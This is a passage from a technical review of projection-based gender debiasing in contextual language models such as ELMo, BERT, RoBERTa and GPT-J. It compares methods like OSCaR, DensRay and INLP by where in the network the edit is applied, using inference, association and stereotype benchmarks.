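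The timing of the edit may explain why editing one layer did more than editing three. Editing the first layer changes the input to everything ELMo computes afterwards. When all three layers are edited at the end, gender information from the first layer has already spread over many dimensions of the other two, so removing one direction leaves most of that information in place. The two experiments also used different gender directions, which could account for some of the difference.

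The first-layer edit did not work for every kind of bias. Dev and colleagues ran similar tests that paired adjectives such as "evil" or "professional" with nationalities and religions. On GloVe, projection raised net neutral from 71.3 to 80.8 percent for nationality and from 71.0 to 79.4 percent for religion. On ELMo's first layer, the same kind of edit lowered it from 69.8 to 62.4 percent for nationality and from 63.5 to 55.1 percent for religion. One explanation they offer is that ELMo's upper layers reintroduce these biases from the context. If so, an edit that reduces gender bias in a contextual model may not reduce other biases.

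### Projection at test time and during fine-tuning

For BERT, Dev and colleagues edited only the embedding layer. "He" and "she" are both single word pieces, so the gender direction was easy to compute. They compared two schedules:

- Test time only: they fine-tuned the unedited model on SNLI and switched the projection on for the bias test. Net neutral fell from 42.1 to 39.6 percent, almost exactly as it did with random directions.
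- Fine-tuning and test time: they kept the projection on throughout. Net neutral rose to 51.6 percent. This gain of 9.5 points is close to the 9.3 points on GloVe, where the classifier had also trained on edited vectors.

The timing of the projection matters because fine-tuning adapts all of BERT's layers to the inputs they receive. "Man" and "woman" differ in many dimensions besides he − she, and layers fine-tuned on unedited vectors can use all of these differences together. Removing one direction at test time leaves the others available. It also gives the layers inputs slightly different from those they were trained on, which may be why the edit had no more effect than a random one. If the projection is applied during fine-tuning, every word has a component of zero along he − she, so the layers cannot learn to use it. Dev and colleagues describe the projection as a constraint on the information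 available to BERT's inner layers.

A developer could also edit the embedding table once, before fine-tuning, and then let fine-tuning change it freely. This can undo the edit. Let w be a row of the table and v the gender direction, with length 1. If the projection stays in the model, the first layer receives w′ = w − (w·v)v. Fine-tuning moves w against the gradient of the loss L, which by the chain rule is

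∂L/∂w = g − (g·v)v, where g = ∂L/∂w′

This gradient has no component along v, so fine-tuning never moves w in that direction. After a one-off edit, the gradient is g, which may well have a component along v. In the earlier example, v was (0.6, 0.8, 0) and projection changed "nurse" to (1.6, −1.2, 3). Suppose a later training step would subtract 0.5v. After a one-off edit, "nurse" becomes (1.3, −1.6, 3), and its component along v is −0.5, which is half its original component towards the female end. If the projection is still applied, the vector stays at (1.6, −1.2, 3).

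*The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (Dev, 2020) gives two conditions for debiasing a contextual model by projection. The projection must apply to the first layer, where vectors don't yet depend on context, and must stay on during later training.

The random directions show that the BERT result is less precise than it looks. The study calls their effect negligible, but applying a random projection during both fine-tuning and testing lowered net neutral by 8.3 points on average, nearly as much as the gender projection raised it. The gender projection still scored 17.8 points above the random ones, so the choice of direction clearly matters. But it is not obvious why removing one arbitrary dimension out of 768 would make a model more biased. Fine-tuning runs may vary a good deal, and the study reports only the average over eight random directions, not their spread.

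### OSCaR: rotating instead of removing

Projecting the gender direction out of every word also affects words that are gendered by definition. With unedited GloVe vectors, a classifier gave a 97 percent probability to the correct answer, that "A matriarch sold a watch" entails "A woman sold a watch". After projection, that probability fell to 16 percent and "neutral" became the most likely answer.

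Dev, Li and colleagues (2020), in *OSCaR*, proposed a method that keeps gender in the vectors but separates it from occupation. The name stands for Orthogonal Subspace Correction and Rectification. The method takes two directions that ought to be unrelated and makes them perpendicular. In the experiments, v₁ is an occupation direction, the first principal component of ten words such as "scientist", "nurse" and "banker", and v₂ is the he–she direction. The method has four steps:

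1. Find the plane that contains v₁ and v₂, and split every word vector into a part within this plane and a remainder.
2. Measure the angle θ′ between v₁ and v₂. The missing angle is θ = 90° − θ′.
3. Rotate each word's part within the plane. The direction v₁ stays where it is, v₂ turns by the full θ, and everything else turns by a smaller angle.
4. Add the unchanged remainder back.

The size of a word's turn depends on φ, the angle between v₁ and the word's part in the plane. On the side of the plane that contains v₂, the turn is

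θφ / θ′ if φ is at most θ′, and θ(180° − φ) / (180° − θ′) if φ is larger.

On the other side, each vector turns by the same angle as its opposite. Suppose v₁ and v₂ are 60° apart, so θ is 30°. A word 30° from the occupation direction turns by 15° to 45°. The gender direction turns from 60° to 90°. A word at 120° turns by 15° to 135°, and one at 180° doesn't move.

The rotation keeps every vector's length and can be reversed, so it doesn't delete any information. "He" and "she" remain far apart, but the direction that separates them no longer overlaps with the occupation direction. The method therefore doesn't provide linear guardedness. A classifier could still learn the old association from the rotated vectors if its training rewarded this.

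On GloVe, OSCaR reduced the WEAT effect size for stereotypically male and female occupations from 1.77 to 0.24, while plain projection reduced it to 0.62. Dev and colleagues also ran a version of WEAT that uses words gendered by definition, for which a high score is desirable. For "he" and "she", the score fell from 1.85 to 0.39 after projection but only to 1.36 after OSCaR.

### The retention test and the results on GloVe

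A model can score well on the inference test by answering neutral to everything. The OSCaR study therefore adds a retention test, in which neutral is always wrong. "The lady bought a bagel" should entail "The woman bought a bagel" and contradict "The man bought a bagel". The test has more than 400,000 such pairs, and the score is the average probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

The study compares plain projection, Hard-Debias, INLP and OSCaR. Its neutral scores for unedited models are lower than those in the 2019 study, partly perhaps because it uses a different list of occupations. These are the results for GloVe, in percent:

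| Edit | Net neutral (bias test) | Correct entailment | Correct contradiction | SNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 89.5 | 84.0 | 87.3 |
| Projection | 38.2 | 81.0 | 71.5 | 87.1 |
| Hard-Debias | 34.7 | 66.8 | 54.4 | 83.3 |
| INLP | 49.9 | 74.8 | 62.4 | 85.9 |
| OSCaR | 40.0 | 84.5 | 74.7 | 86.9 |

INLP reduced bias the most, but it also made the classifier much worse at recognising that a lady is a woman. OSCaR did slightly better than plain projection on all three gender scores. Every method that raised the neutral score lowered both retention scores, and for plain projection the losses (8.5 and 12.5 points) were larger than the gain (6.1 points). Some of the apparent debiasing of GloVe may therefore be a general shift towards neutral answers about people.

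### The results on RoBERTa

Dev and colleagues edited only the embedding layer of RoBERTa-base. That layer remained trainable, so fine-tuning on SNLI could change the vectors further. In the study's final 2021 version, plain projection raised net neutral from 34.9 to 48.9 percent. OSCaR raised it to 56.6 percent, more than INLP achieved on GloVe.

These results contradict the general claim that projection cannot affect RoBERTa. Plain projection closed about a fifth of the gap between RoBERTa's score and a perfect one, but only about a tenth of the gap for GloVe. But RoBERTa remained far from neutral even with OSCaR.

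The retention scores also favour RoBERTa. Projection lowered correct entailments on GloVe from 89.5 to 81.0 percent, but on RoBERTa they rose slightly, from 94.9 to 95.9 percent. The first version of the study, from 2020, reported different figures for RoBERTa, which also appear in Dev's dissertation:

| RoBERTa-base | Unedited | Projection | OSCaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net neutral, 2020 version | 36.4 | 48.1 | 47.4 |
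| Net neutral, 2021 version | 34.9 | 48.9 | 56.6 |
| Correct entailment, 2020 version | 96.6 | 92.1 | 96.3 |
| Correct entailment, 2021 version | 94.9 | 95.9 | – |

Plain projection reduces bias by a similar amount in both versions, which makes this the most reliable result here. OSCaR outperforms projection only in the later version. The retention result also changed. In the 2020 version, projection lowered RoBERTa's correct entailments by 4.5 points and its correct contradictions by 7.0 points, from 97.2 to 90.2 percent. Both losses are smaller than GloVe's, so both versions show that RoBERTa retained more correct gender information than GloVe, but it is much less certain that RoBERTa lost none.

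### Why RoBERTa might retain more gender information

One possible explanation is that RoBERTa's later layers preserve or rebuild the legitimate gender information that projection weakens at the input. After projection, the vectors for "lady" and "gentleman" still differ in many dimensions, and 12 pretrained layers can combine these differences in ways that a small classifier on top of GloVe cannot. The test sentences contain no other clues to the person's gender, such as pronouns, so the layers would have to recover it from what remains in the vector for "lady".

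This explanation doesn't show why later layers would rebuild the gender of "lady" more than the stereotype about "nurse", since they could presumably rebuild both. One possible reason is that the gender signal is stronger for "lady", which refers to a woman in nearly every sentence of the training text where it appears, while "nurse" only refers to women more often than men. A weakened stereotype may therefore be harder to recover than a weakened definition.

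Contextual models also don't always make good use of available gender information. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) gives a Dutch BERT model sentences such as "De man is een verpleger" ("The man is a nurse") and checks whether the vector for the occupation falls on the male or female side of a gender direction. Its subtitle refers to cases in which BERT ignores explicit gender cues. Rebuilding should therefore be measured in each model.

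Alternatively, the model may relearn gender during fine-tuning. Dev and colleagues say that only a tiny fraction of SNLI tests gender relations, but in a large corpus that may be enough to teach a model that "lady" and "man" conflict. The model can learn this from the other 767 dimensions even if the projection is applied throughout fine-tuning, and without the projection, fine-tuning can also restore the removed component.

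The results for INLP in the 2020 version fit this explanation. INLP and Hard-Debias are hard to repeat at every training step, so the team applied them once, before fine-tuning. INLP was the strongest method on GloVe, but it left RoBERTa's net neutral score almost unchanged, at 36.6 percent compared with 36.4. In another experiment, the team predicted occupations from biographies using RoBERTa without fine-tuning. INLP reduced the gap in accuracy between women and men from 0.19 to 0.13, more than plain projection (0.15) or OSCaR (0.14). Since INLP affected RoBERTa here, Dev and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning erased most of its effect in the inference test. However, the two experiments used different tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

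The biography experiment also shows that editing the input table can affect the outputs of RoBERTa's later layers without fine-tuning, but not how much gender information those layers rebuild.

Freezing the embedding table during fine-tuning would help to separate the explanations, because any recovery would have to happen in the layers above. However, Dev and colleagues report that results varied widely when they froze the embeddings, which limits what this test can show. Random variation alone could explain a change as small as the one from 94.9 to 95.9 percent. The available evidence doesn't distinguish between rebuilding, relearning and chance, and more than one of them may be at work.

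### Limits of the inference test

All these comparisons use a single task with very simple sentences. *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* (2025) contrasts the generic sentences in this task with its own examples, which come from community reports of harmful model outputs. As its title indicates, it does not find that inference measures bias better than the probabilities a language model gives to words.

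Neutral is not always clearly the right answer. "The accountant ate a bagel" arguably does contradict "The girl ate a bagel", because accountants are adults. The occupation list in the OSCaR study includes "waiter" and "landlord", which many people read as male by definition. Such cases lower the best score a sensible model could reach, though they affect edited and unedited models alike.

*Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference* (Dawkins, 2021) reports a related problem that doesn't involve occupations. A classifier built on GloVe treated male as the default, giving a 93 percent probability that "A person prepared a meal" entails "He prepared a meal" but only 24 percent for "She prepared a meal". After INLP, both probabilities were about 87 percent. A model that can't detect gender tends to treat "she" like "a person", so it leans towards entailment instead of the correct label,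 neutral. To predict neutral reliably, a model must detect that "she" is female without treating the person's gender as given. OSCaR narrowed the gap between male and female nouns in this test but widened the difference between "he" and "she".

The training data also strongly affects the score. When Dev and colleagues trained on MultiNLI, a more varied inference corpus, instead of SNLI, RoBERTa's net neutral score was only 1.4 percent and GloVe's 7.2 percent. Kaneko and Bollegala used MultiNLI when they compared their debiasing method with this projection, so their scores aren't comparable with those above.

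In one experiment, *MABEL* (2022) kept BERT fixed and trained only a linear classifier on SNLI. Accuracy on the bias test started high and fell noticeably during training. BERT's vectors had not changed, so the fall must have come from what the classifier learned, although a barely trained classifier may also favour the neutral label for reasons unrelated to gender. Some of the bias that remains after projection may therefore come from the task data, and editing the vectors would not remove it.

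The experiments on BERT and RoBERTa edited only the input table. In *Projective Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Language Models*, Dawkins, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2024) instead applied projections in BERT's last layers. The share of neutral answers on the inference test rose from 38 percent to as much as 80 percent, depending on which layers they edited.

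## Experiments varying where in BERT the projection is applied

A developer can subtract a gender direction from BERT's word vectors at the embedding layer or after any later layer. Experiments that edit only the embedding layer can't show whether editing a later layer would work better.

### DensRay: one direction for each layer

Liang, Dufter and Schütze, in *Monolingual and Multilingual Reduction of Gender Bias in Contextualized Representations* (2020), edited every layer of BERT at once. They estimated one gender direction per layer with a method called DensRay. It looks for a direction along which male and female vectors lie far apart, while vectors of the same gender lie close together. For each pair of gendered words v and w, let d_vw be the difference between their vectors. DensRay chooses the vector q of length 1 that maximises

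α₁ Σ_different (q·d_vw)² − α₂ Σ_same (q·d_vw)²

The first sum covers pairs of opposite gender, the second covers pairs of the same gender, and α₁ and α₂ are weights. The solution is the leading eigenvector of a matrix built from the differences, so the method needs no iterative training.

Suppose the male vectors are (2, 3) and (2, −3) and the female vectors are (0, 3) and (0, −3). The second coordinate varies more than the first but is unrelated to gender. Its squared differences add up to 72 for opposite-gender pairs and 72 for same-gender pairs, so the two sums cancel when weighted equally. The sums for the first coordinate are 16 and 0, so DensRay returns the first axis. Principal component analysis of the four vectors would return the second axis.

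Liang and colleagues used equal weights and equal numbers of male and female vectors. Under those conditions, the spread within each gender cancels, and DensRay's score for a direction q reduces to a multiple of (q·d)², where d is the difference between the group means. DensRay then gives the same direction as mean projection, which guarantees linear guardedness on the fitting sample. Directions perpendicular to d add nothing to the score, which may be why removing extra dimensions harmed the model without reducing bias further.

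Liang and colleagues used 23 male and 23 female words as the gendered words, such as "father" and "sister". They took the words' vectors from Wikipedia text, using 5,000 occurrences for BERT-base and 10,000 for BERT-large. As BERT processes a sentence, the edit subtracts the component along q from every word's vector, including those of gendered words like "mother", and passes the result to the next layer. Dev and colleagues, in their unsuccessful ELMo experiment, instead edited the layers only after ELMo had computed all of them.

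### Results on occupation templates

The main test uses 320 sentences such as "___ is a professor", in which BERT predicts the hidden first word. The bias score is the average absolute difference between the log probabilities of "he" and "she". For "professor", BERT-base gave "he" a probability of 0.84 and "she" 0.13, a log-probability difference of 1.86. After the edit, the probabilities were 0.53 and 0.37, a difference of 0.36.

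The table compares DensRay with two other methods. One removes the first principal component of the gendered words' vectors at every layer. The other, conceptor debiasing, shrinks vectors along many directions by different amounts. Liang and colleagues applied conceptor debiasing only to the last layer, because applying it to every layer made BERT extremely poor at predicting words. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks.

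| Model and edit | Average he–she gap | Probability of "he" plus "she" | Perplexity | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, unedited | 1.98 | 0.85 | 3.77 | 70.78 |
| BERT-base, principal component | 0.42 | 0.77 | 3.95 | 70.37 |
| BERT-base, conceptor | 0.68 | 0.28 | 4.46 | 70.18 |
| BERT-base, DensRay | 0.36 | 0.86 | 3.81 | 70.75 |
| BERT-large, unedited | 1.82 | 0.82 | 3.29 | 75.82 |
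| BERT-large, principal component | 0.69 | 0.63 | 3.85 | 73.15 |
| BERT-large, conceptor | 1.03 | 0.61 | 4.13 | 72.20 |
| BERT-large, DensRay | 0.49 | 0.77 | 3.35 | 74.94 |

A gap of 1.98 means that BERT-base typically assigned one pronoun about seven times the probability of the other. After DensRay, the ratio was about 1.4. The standard deviation of the gaps also fell from 1.39 to 0.07, so strongly stereotyped occupations no longer stood out. DensRay did little harm to performance on GLUE. BERT-base's average score was stable, although it lost up to 1.1 points on four tasks and gained on two others.

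This is strong evidence that projection can change a contextual model's predictions without retraining. However, the test compares "he" with "she", which is close to the contrast that the projection removes, so it can't detect other associations that survive. The templates also never state the person's gender, so they don't show whether the edited model still predicts "she" in a sentence about someone's mother. The small rise in perplexity is only weak evidence that it does, because few words in ordinary text are pronouns.

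The association tests gave inconsistent results, and none of the three methods was consistently best. On SEAT, the sentence version, DensRay reduced BERT-base's effect size from 1.04 to 0.36 for careers and family, and from 0.81 to 0.41 for science and arts. For mathematics and arts, it moved the effect size further from zero, from 0.17 to −0.47 in BERT-base and from 0.38 to −0.73 in BERT-large.

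The edit was also much weaker in multilingual BERT. With directions estimated from English, the gap fell from 1.66 to 1.33 on English templates and from 1.39 to 1.22 on 302 Chinese templates. The combined probability of the two Chinese pronouns fell from 0.31 to 0.17, so the edit also made the model worse at predicting a pronoun where one belonged.

### Effects by layer and attention head

Editing all layers worked better than editing only the last one, for both DensRay and the principal component. When Liang and colleagues edited one layer of BERT-base at a time, edits to layers 7 to 10 had the largest effect on the results of the template and association tests. They conclude that BERT processes gender mostly in its upper layers.

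The layers above an edit could also produce this pattern. After an early edit, BERT has many layers left in which to rebuild the gender signal, as it did for parts of speech in the *Amnesic Probing* experiments. At the last layer, the projection may remove the wrong direction. The team estimated the direction from the vectors of words such as "father", but the prediction depends on the vector at the masked position, where "he" and "she" may differ along a different direction. Layers 7 to 10 could be a compromise between these two problems even if gender information were spread evenly across the layers.

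Liang and colleagues also applied DensRay to each attention head separately. All the scores lay between 1.0 and 1.4, so the team infers that no single head is responsible for gender. The comparison between heads supports this, but the scores are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the effect of editing one head as negligible. The unedited model scored 1.98, so editing any one head would have cut the gap by at least 29 percent. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

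A different technique also suggests that bias is distributed over many heads. In *Gender Biases and Where to Find Them*, Joniak and Aizawa (2022) kept BERT-base's weights fixed and searched for parts of its attention heads to switch off so that the vectors for occupation words became perpendicular to those for gendered words. Removing small blocks of the heads' matrices reduced several bias scores, and it removed no complete heads with the smallest blocks and at most 8 of 144 with the largest.

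Joniak and Aizawa then retrained only layers 1 to 4 for the same objective. The share of cases in which BERT preferred a stereotypical sentence fell from 62.8 percent to 53.5 percent, where 50 is ideal. Retraining all layers gave 56.9 percent, and retraining only the last gave 61.6 percent. The best layer to edit depends on the method and the measure, so this result need not contradict the importance of layers 7 to 10. Retraining and projection act differently, and retraining layers 1 to 4 did not give the best result on SEAT.

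### Refitting the direction after each edit

Liang and colleagues estimated all the gender directions from the unedited model and then applied all the edits at once. They acknowledge that editing one layer changes the gender direction at the next, and describe their approach as a compromise that saves time.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and Poria (2020), in *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT*, fitted the gender directions one layer at a time. They started with two versions of a text that differed only in gendered words such as "queen" and "king". At each layer, they took the first principal component of the differences between matching word vectors and projected it out before running the next layer.

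The newly fitted directions were much less similar to the embedding layer's direction than the directions fitted on unedited BERT were. This supports the concern that an edit changes the direction in higher layers. It also suggests that the directions in unedited BERT are similar largely because they reflect one signal that the residual connections carry up through the layers.

To test the edited model, the team trained small networks on its vectors to rate the emotions in tweets. They then compared the ratings for pairs of sentences such as "Alan feels angry" and "Jasmine feels angry". With ordinary BERT, the network for anger rated the male version higher in 366 of 385 comparisons and the female version higher in 18. With the edited model, it rated the male version higher in 212 and the female version higher in 161. Its ratings of real tweets were about as accurate as before, with a correlation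 to the reference scores of 0.626 instead of 0.627. Most of the average differences between male and female versions also shrank, and the difference for joy fell by 64 percent.

These networks trained on edited vectors, so they could not learn to rely on the removed components. Bhardwaj and colleagues also did not run the same test with directions from unedited BERT. Their results show that sequential projection can work, but not how much refitting contributes.

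### Adding projections backwards from the output

Dawkins and colleagues first edited BERT's output, then added edits at progressively earlier points in the model. They studied next-sentence prediction, one of BERT's original training tasks, in which the model predicts whether one sentence could follow another. The prediction uses only the vector of a marker at the start of the text. After layer 12, a small step called the pooler converts this vector into the final sentence vector, which a classifier takes as input.

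The edits accumulate in this order:

1. The final sentence vector, after the pooler.
2. The marker's vector after layer 12, before the pooler.
3. The vectors of all words after layer 11, including the marker's.
4. The queries, keys and values of the 12 attention heads in layer 11, each with its own direction.

At each place, the team fed in pairs of sentences that differed only in gender and applied principal component analysis to the differences between their representations. In places 2 and 3, they tried removing one or two components. They also tried a softer projection, called information weighting, that shrinks each component in proportion to the variance it explains. For example, a component that explains 60 percent of the variance loses 60 percent of its length. The combinations gave 74 edited models.

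To measure bias, they corrected and extended part of StereoSet, a collection of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. In one example, BERT considered it very plausible that a mother in a polka dot dress likes to bake, with a probability of 0.999, but gave only 0.025 to her wanting to go back to school for another degree. For a father in polka dot trousers, both continuations scored about 0.99. The original StereoSet had no such gender-swapped control, so a sentence could lose simply because it was long or odd. The bias strength of an example adds up the two advantages of the stereotypical continuation:

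s = [p(stereotype) − p(anti-stereotype)] + [p_swapped(stereotype) − p_swapped(anti-stereotype)]

Here "p_swapped" is for the version with the other gender, in which the two continuations exchange labels. In the example, s = 0.973 − 0.004 = 0.969. The overall score is the average for the most biased tenth of the examples. A second measure, distance, records how differently BERT treats unrelated continuations in the two versions. BERT correctly gave "Tomorrow is supposed to be cooler than today" a probability of only 0.015 after a sentence about a men's retreat, but 0.999 after the same sentence about women.

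For the gender-occupation inference test, the team calculated a fairness score by multiplying the share of neutral answers by the share of occupations for which the answer is the same for men and women. Higher fairness scores are better, whereas lower values are better for strength and distance.

| Edits | Bias strength | Distance | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 0.705 | 0.038 |
| SentenceDebias | 0.311 | 0.701 | 0.038 |
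| Final sentence vector | 0.308 | 0.597 | 0.123 |
| Also the marker's vector after layer 12 | 0.288 | 0.532 | 0.137 |
| Also all word vectors after layer 11 | 0.247 | 0.449 | 0.649 |
| Also attention in layer 11 | 0.194 | 0.368 | 0.412 |

Except in the first two rows, each figure is the best of several settings, and the figures in a row can come from different models. The later rows had more chances to produce a good score, with 32 settings each compared with 2 for the final sentence vector. But this can't explain the whole trend, because the proportion of models with lower bias strength than unedited BERT was also higher in the later rows. It was 0 of 2 with only the final edit, 4 of 8 when layer 12 was added, 28 of 32 when layer 11 was added, and 27 of 32 when attention was added.

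The strength score also depends on few examples. The team started with 242 and discarded the badly constructed ones, so the most biased tenth contains at most about 24. Small differences between rows are therefore uncertain.

### Why the final vector is too late

BERT has already compared the two sentences when it produces the final sentence vector, so a stereotype can be present in that vector as a low plausibility for the second sentence rather than as gender information. Suppose the vector's first coordinate represents gender, the second represents plausibility, and the classifier uses only the second. The sentence about the mother and her degree has the vector (1, −3), and the one about the father has (−1, 3). Removing gender gives (0, −3) and (0, 3), which leaves the classifier's scores as far apart as before.

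Applying the projection after layer 11 changes the vectors before layer 12, the last layer that passes information between words. In layer 12, the marker can then no longer copy the removed component from "mother" and combine it with information about the degree. Some bias can remain because the first 11 layers have already mixed information from different words, so the vector for "degree" may reflect that the sentence is about a mother.

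Editing only the marker after layer 12 does not affect this exchange. Editing the other words after layer 12 would do nothing, because the classifier never uses their vectors. This would explain why the fairness score rises so sharply when the edit covers all words after layer 11.

The attention edit changes both how much weight each word gives to the others and what information the head copies between them. Attention weights depend on the dot product of a query and a key. If a match in gender raises the score between "she" and "mother" by 2, the weight on "mother" relative to the other words grows by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4. Projection can remove this increase. Editing the values also reduces the gender information that the head copies. Dawkins and colleagues always edited queries, keys and values together, so their results don't show which of the three matters most.

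The paper describes applying the projections to BERT after fine-tuning. Dev and colleagues found that editing the embedding layer at that same stage did not help. Applying the projection late in the network may explain the better result, because after layer 11 only one layer and the classifier can still use the remaining gender information.

### Accuracy and the choice of settings

The models with the largest reductions in bias were also much less accurate on the inference task. The model with a bias strength of 0.194 classified 67.1 percent of ordinary SNLI pairs correctly, and the model with a strength of 0.247 classified 77.9 percent correctly, compared with 88.9 percent for unedited BERT. For the fairness column, Dawkins and colleagues therefore considered only models that lost no more than about 5 percent of accuracy.

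The 5-point limit on accuracy loss largely explains the apparent fall in fairness from 0.649 to 0.412 when the attention edit is added. The model that scored 0.649 lost 5.2 points, leaving it at 83.7 percent accuracy. Among the layer-11 models that lost less than 5 points, the best fairness score was 0.321. The 0.412 also seems to be an error, since the full results give 0.494 for the same settings. Another model with the attention edit scored 0.526 at 85.0 percent accuracy. Under a strict 5-point limit, editing attention therefore improves the best fairness score.

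Applying information weighting to the final sentence vector raised SNLI accuracy in all 37 comparisons, from an average of 75.6 to 81.4 percent, which is the most useful practical finding. Removing a second component after layer 11 without weighting worsened bias strength. In the 24 other layer-11 settings, adding the attention edit always reduced bias strength. As with DensRay, removing more dimensions did not reliably remove more bias.

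Across the models, bias strength and fairness had a rank correlation of 0.040 (p = 0.73), so a developer who picks the edit with the lowest bias in next-sentence prediction has no reason to expect the fairest inferences. The two goals don't necessarily conflict, since the model with a fairness score of 0.526 also had a bias strength of 0.248, below the original 0.307. Dawkins and colleagues recommend choosing the settings with examples from the intended task, which is practical because computing the directions requires only a few sentences and no retraining.

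A model can score well on fairness and still have lost general ability. One layer-11 model scored 0.917 by giving neutral answers to 96 percent of the bias test, but its accuracy on ordinary pairs was only 69.7 percent. A retention test, which checks whether the model still treats a "lady" as a "woman", is needed to tell a fair model from one that no longer recognises gender.

### Editing RoBERTa's layers

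Neither Liang and colleagues nor Dawkins and colleagues tested RoBERTa. Dawkins and colleagues say their method applies directly to it, which is plausible because its architecture is similar to BERT's. But half of their evaluation does not apply to RoBERTa, because its original training did not include next-sentence prediction.

The closest evidence on RoBERTa comes from Kaneko and Bollegala, who compared the first, last and all layers of RoBERTa-base. Instead of subtracting a direction, they retrained the model to make the vectors of stereotyped words perpendicular to those of gendered words, with a penalty for changing other information. These are the SEAT effect sizes at the last layer, and the average score on five language tasks:

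| Layers and words | Careers and family | Mathematics and arts | Science and arts | Task average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.21 | 1.34 | 1.01 | 80.6 |
| First layer | 1.15 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 68.8 |
| Last layer | 1.17 | −0.60 | 0.45 | 69.3 |
| All layers | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 68.7 |
| All layers, random words | 1.39 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 66.5 |

Treating all layers worked best, in line with the projection results on BERT. But the control in the last row used randomly assigned words and still cut two of the three effect sizes by more than half, so those two tests overstate how much gender bias the method removed. The career test is more convincing because its effect size fell substantially only when all layers were treated with the right words.

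RoBERTa's loss of about 12 points on the language tasks also occurred with random words, so it must come mainly from the retraining rather than from removing gender. BERT lost less than one point, and Kaneko and Bollegala suspect that RoBERTa is more sensitive to fine-tuning. A projection leaves the weights unchanged, so it might avoid this damage. DensRay reduced BERT's performance only slightly, but the same may not be true for RoBERTa.

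Kaneko and Bollegala also compared their method with a projection at BERT's embedding layer, using the inference test. The average probability of a neutral answer was 82.3 percent for the original model, 85.5 percent with the projection and 87.8 percent with all layers retrained. Retraining all layers with random words gave 85.8 percent, so only about 2 points of the 5.5-point improvement depended on choosing the right words.

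### Decoder models

Models such as GPT-2 and Llama are decoders, which predict each word from the words before it. Like BERT, they pass vectors through many transformer layers, so where an edit is made should matter in them too.

Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, tested this in experiments posted on the forum LessWrong. They used GPT-J, a 28-layer model, and sentence pairs such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". At one layer, the test replaced the component of one sentence's vectors along a candidate direction with the other sentence's component. If the direction contains the gender information the model uses, the prediction should change accordingly, for instance by making "pink" more or less likely.

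Projecting out the direction between the output vectors of "she" and "he" worked at BERT's last layer but failed in the middle of the network. A direction from an ordinary linear classifier did almost as badly there, but one found by RLACE worked fairly well. The effective directions at different layers could also have a low cosine similarity, and they seemed to change gradually from layer to layer. A developer who estimates one direction at the output and subtracts it at every layer would therefore miss much of the gender signal in earlier layers.

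These experiments were small and informal, and used 11 test patterns written for them. In a later note, Fabien reports that removing the gender direction did not consistently reduce bias on benchmarks. That fits the lack of correlation between the two outcomes in BERT, since success on sentences about "he" and "she" does not necessarily carry over to tests of stereotypes.

In *Backpack Language Models* (2023), projecting he − she out of the profession's embedding only slightly reduced a small decoder's gender bias in sentences such as "My CEO said that ___". On average, the model originally assigned one pronoun 7.02 times the probability of the other, and the edit reduced this ratio only to 6.72. Adjusting the amount removed for each profession did not help. Unlike DensRay, this edit changed one word at the input and did not modify any later layer.

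The same paper describes a design called a Backpack that keeps some advantages of a static table. It stores several fixed vectors for each word and predicts from a weighted sum of them. The context sets the weights but can't change the vectors. For many professions, one of these vectors encoded the stereotyped pronoun. Setting that vector to zero reduced the ratio from 4.34 to 2.88, and shrinking it by the best amount for each profession reduced the ratio to 2.16. No later layer can restore what this edit removes from the vector, although the remaining vectors can still favour one pronoun.

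Later work applies projections inside larger decoders. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*, by Cyberey, Ji and Evans, extracts a gender vector without labelled data and uses projection to control how strongly it affects predictions. *Dual Debiasing* (2025) edits the feed-forward steps of Llama models. It reduced gender bias in word prediction and coreference with little effect on general performance, but Llama 3's performance dropped more than the other models', possibly because the edit covered too many of its layers.

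Keeping legitimate gender information remains difficult. *Dual Debiasing* is explicitly designed to protect it, but in layer 26 of one model the edit removed 69.4 percent of the covariance with factual gender as well as 99.6 percent of the covariance with stereotypes. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) found that LEACE greatly reduced a language model's use of factual cues, such as the fact that a waitress is a woman. The paper's own projection method, SPLICE, preserved or increased the model's use of these cues.

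Edits to very small parts of a model have had less success. In *GKnow* (2026), switching off only the neurons associated with stereotypes, but not with factual gender, was not enough to change the final predictions. This is consistent with the evidence from BERT's attention heads that gender bias is spread over many components.

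## Benchmark comparisons of projection and retraining

Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) compared five debiasing methods, including both projection and retraining, on the same models and tests in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*. They tested BERT-base, RoBERTa-base, GPT-2 and ALBERT (a compact variant of BERT) on SEAT and on two collections of stereotypes, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Experiments on where to project in BERT, by contrast, mostly compare one projection with another.

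### StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs

Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020) introduced *StereoSet*. One of its gender items is "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with the options "soft" (stereotypical), "determined" (anti-stereotypical) and "fish" (unrelated). The stereotype score is the percentage of items for which a model gives the stereotypical option a higher probability than the anti-stereotypical one, so 50 means no overall preference. The language modelling score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model gives a meaningful option a higher probability than the unrelated one, ideally 100.

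Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) built *CrowS-Pairs* from pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. In one pair, a sentence describes a discovery as something "you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and the other sentence replaces "female" with "male". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the more stereotypical sentence, and 50 is ideal. Of the 1,508 pairs, 262 concern gender.

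Nangia and colleagues' original scoring method hides each shared word in turn, scores how well the model predicts it given "female" or "male", and adds up the scores. Meade and colleagues doubted that these sums were well calibrated, so they hide "female" and "male" instead and compare their probabilities. Nangia and colleagues had avoided this comparison because a word can get a higher probability just by being more common. Because the methods differ, scores from the two studies are not comparable.

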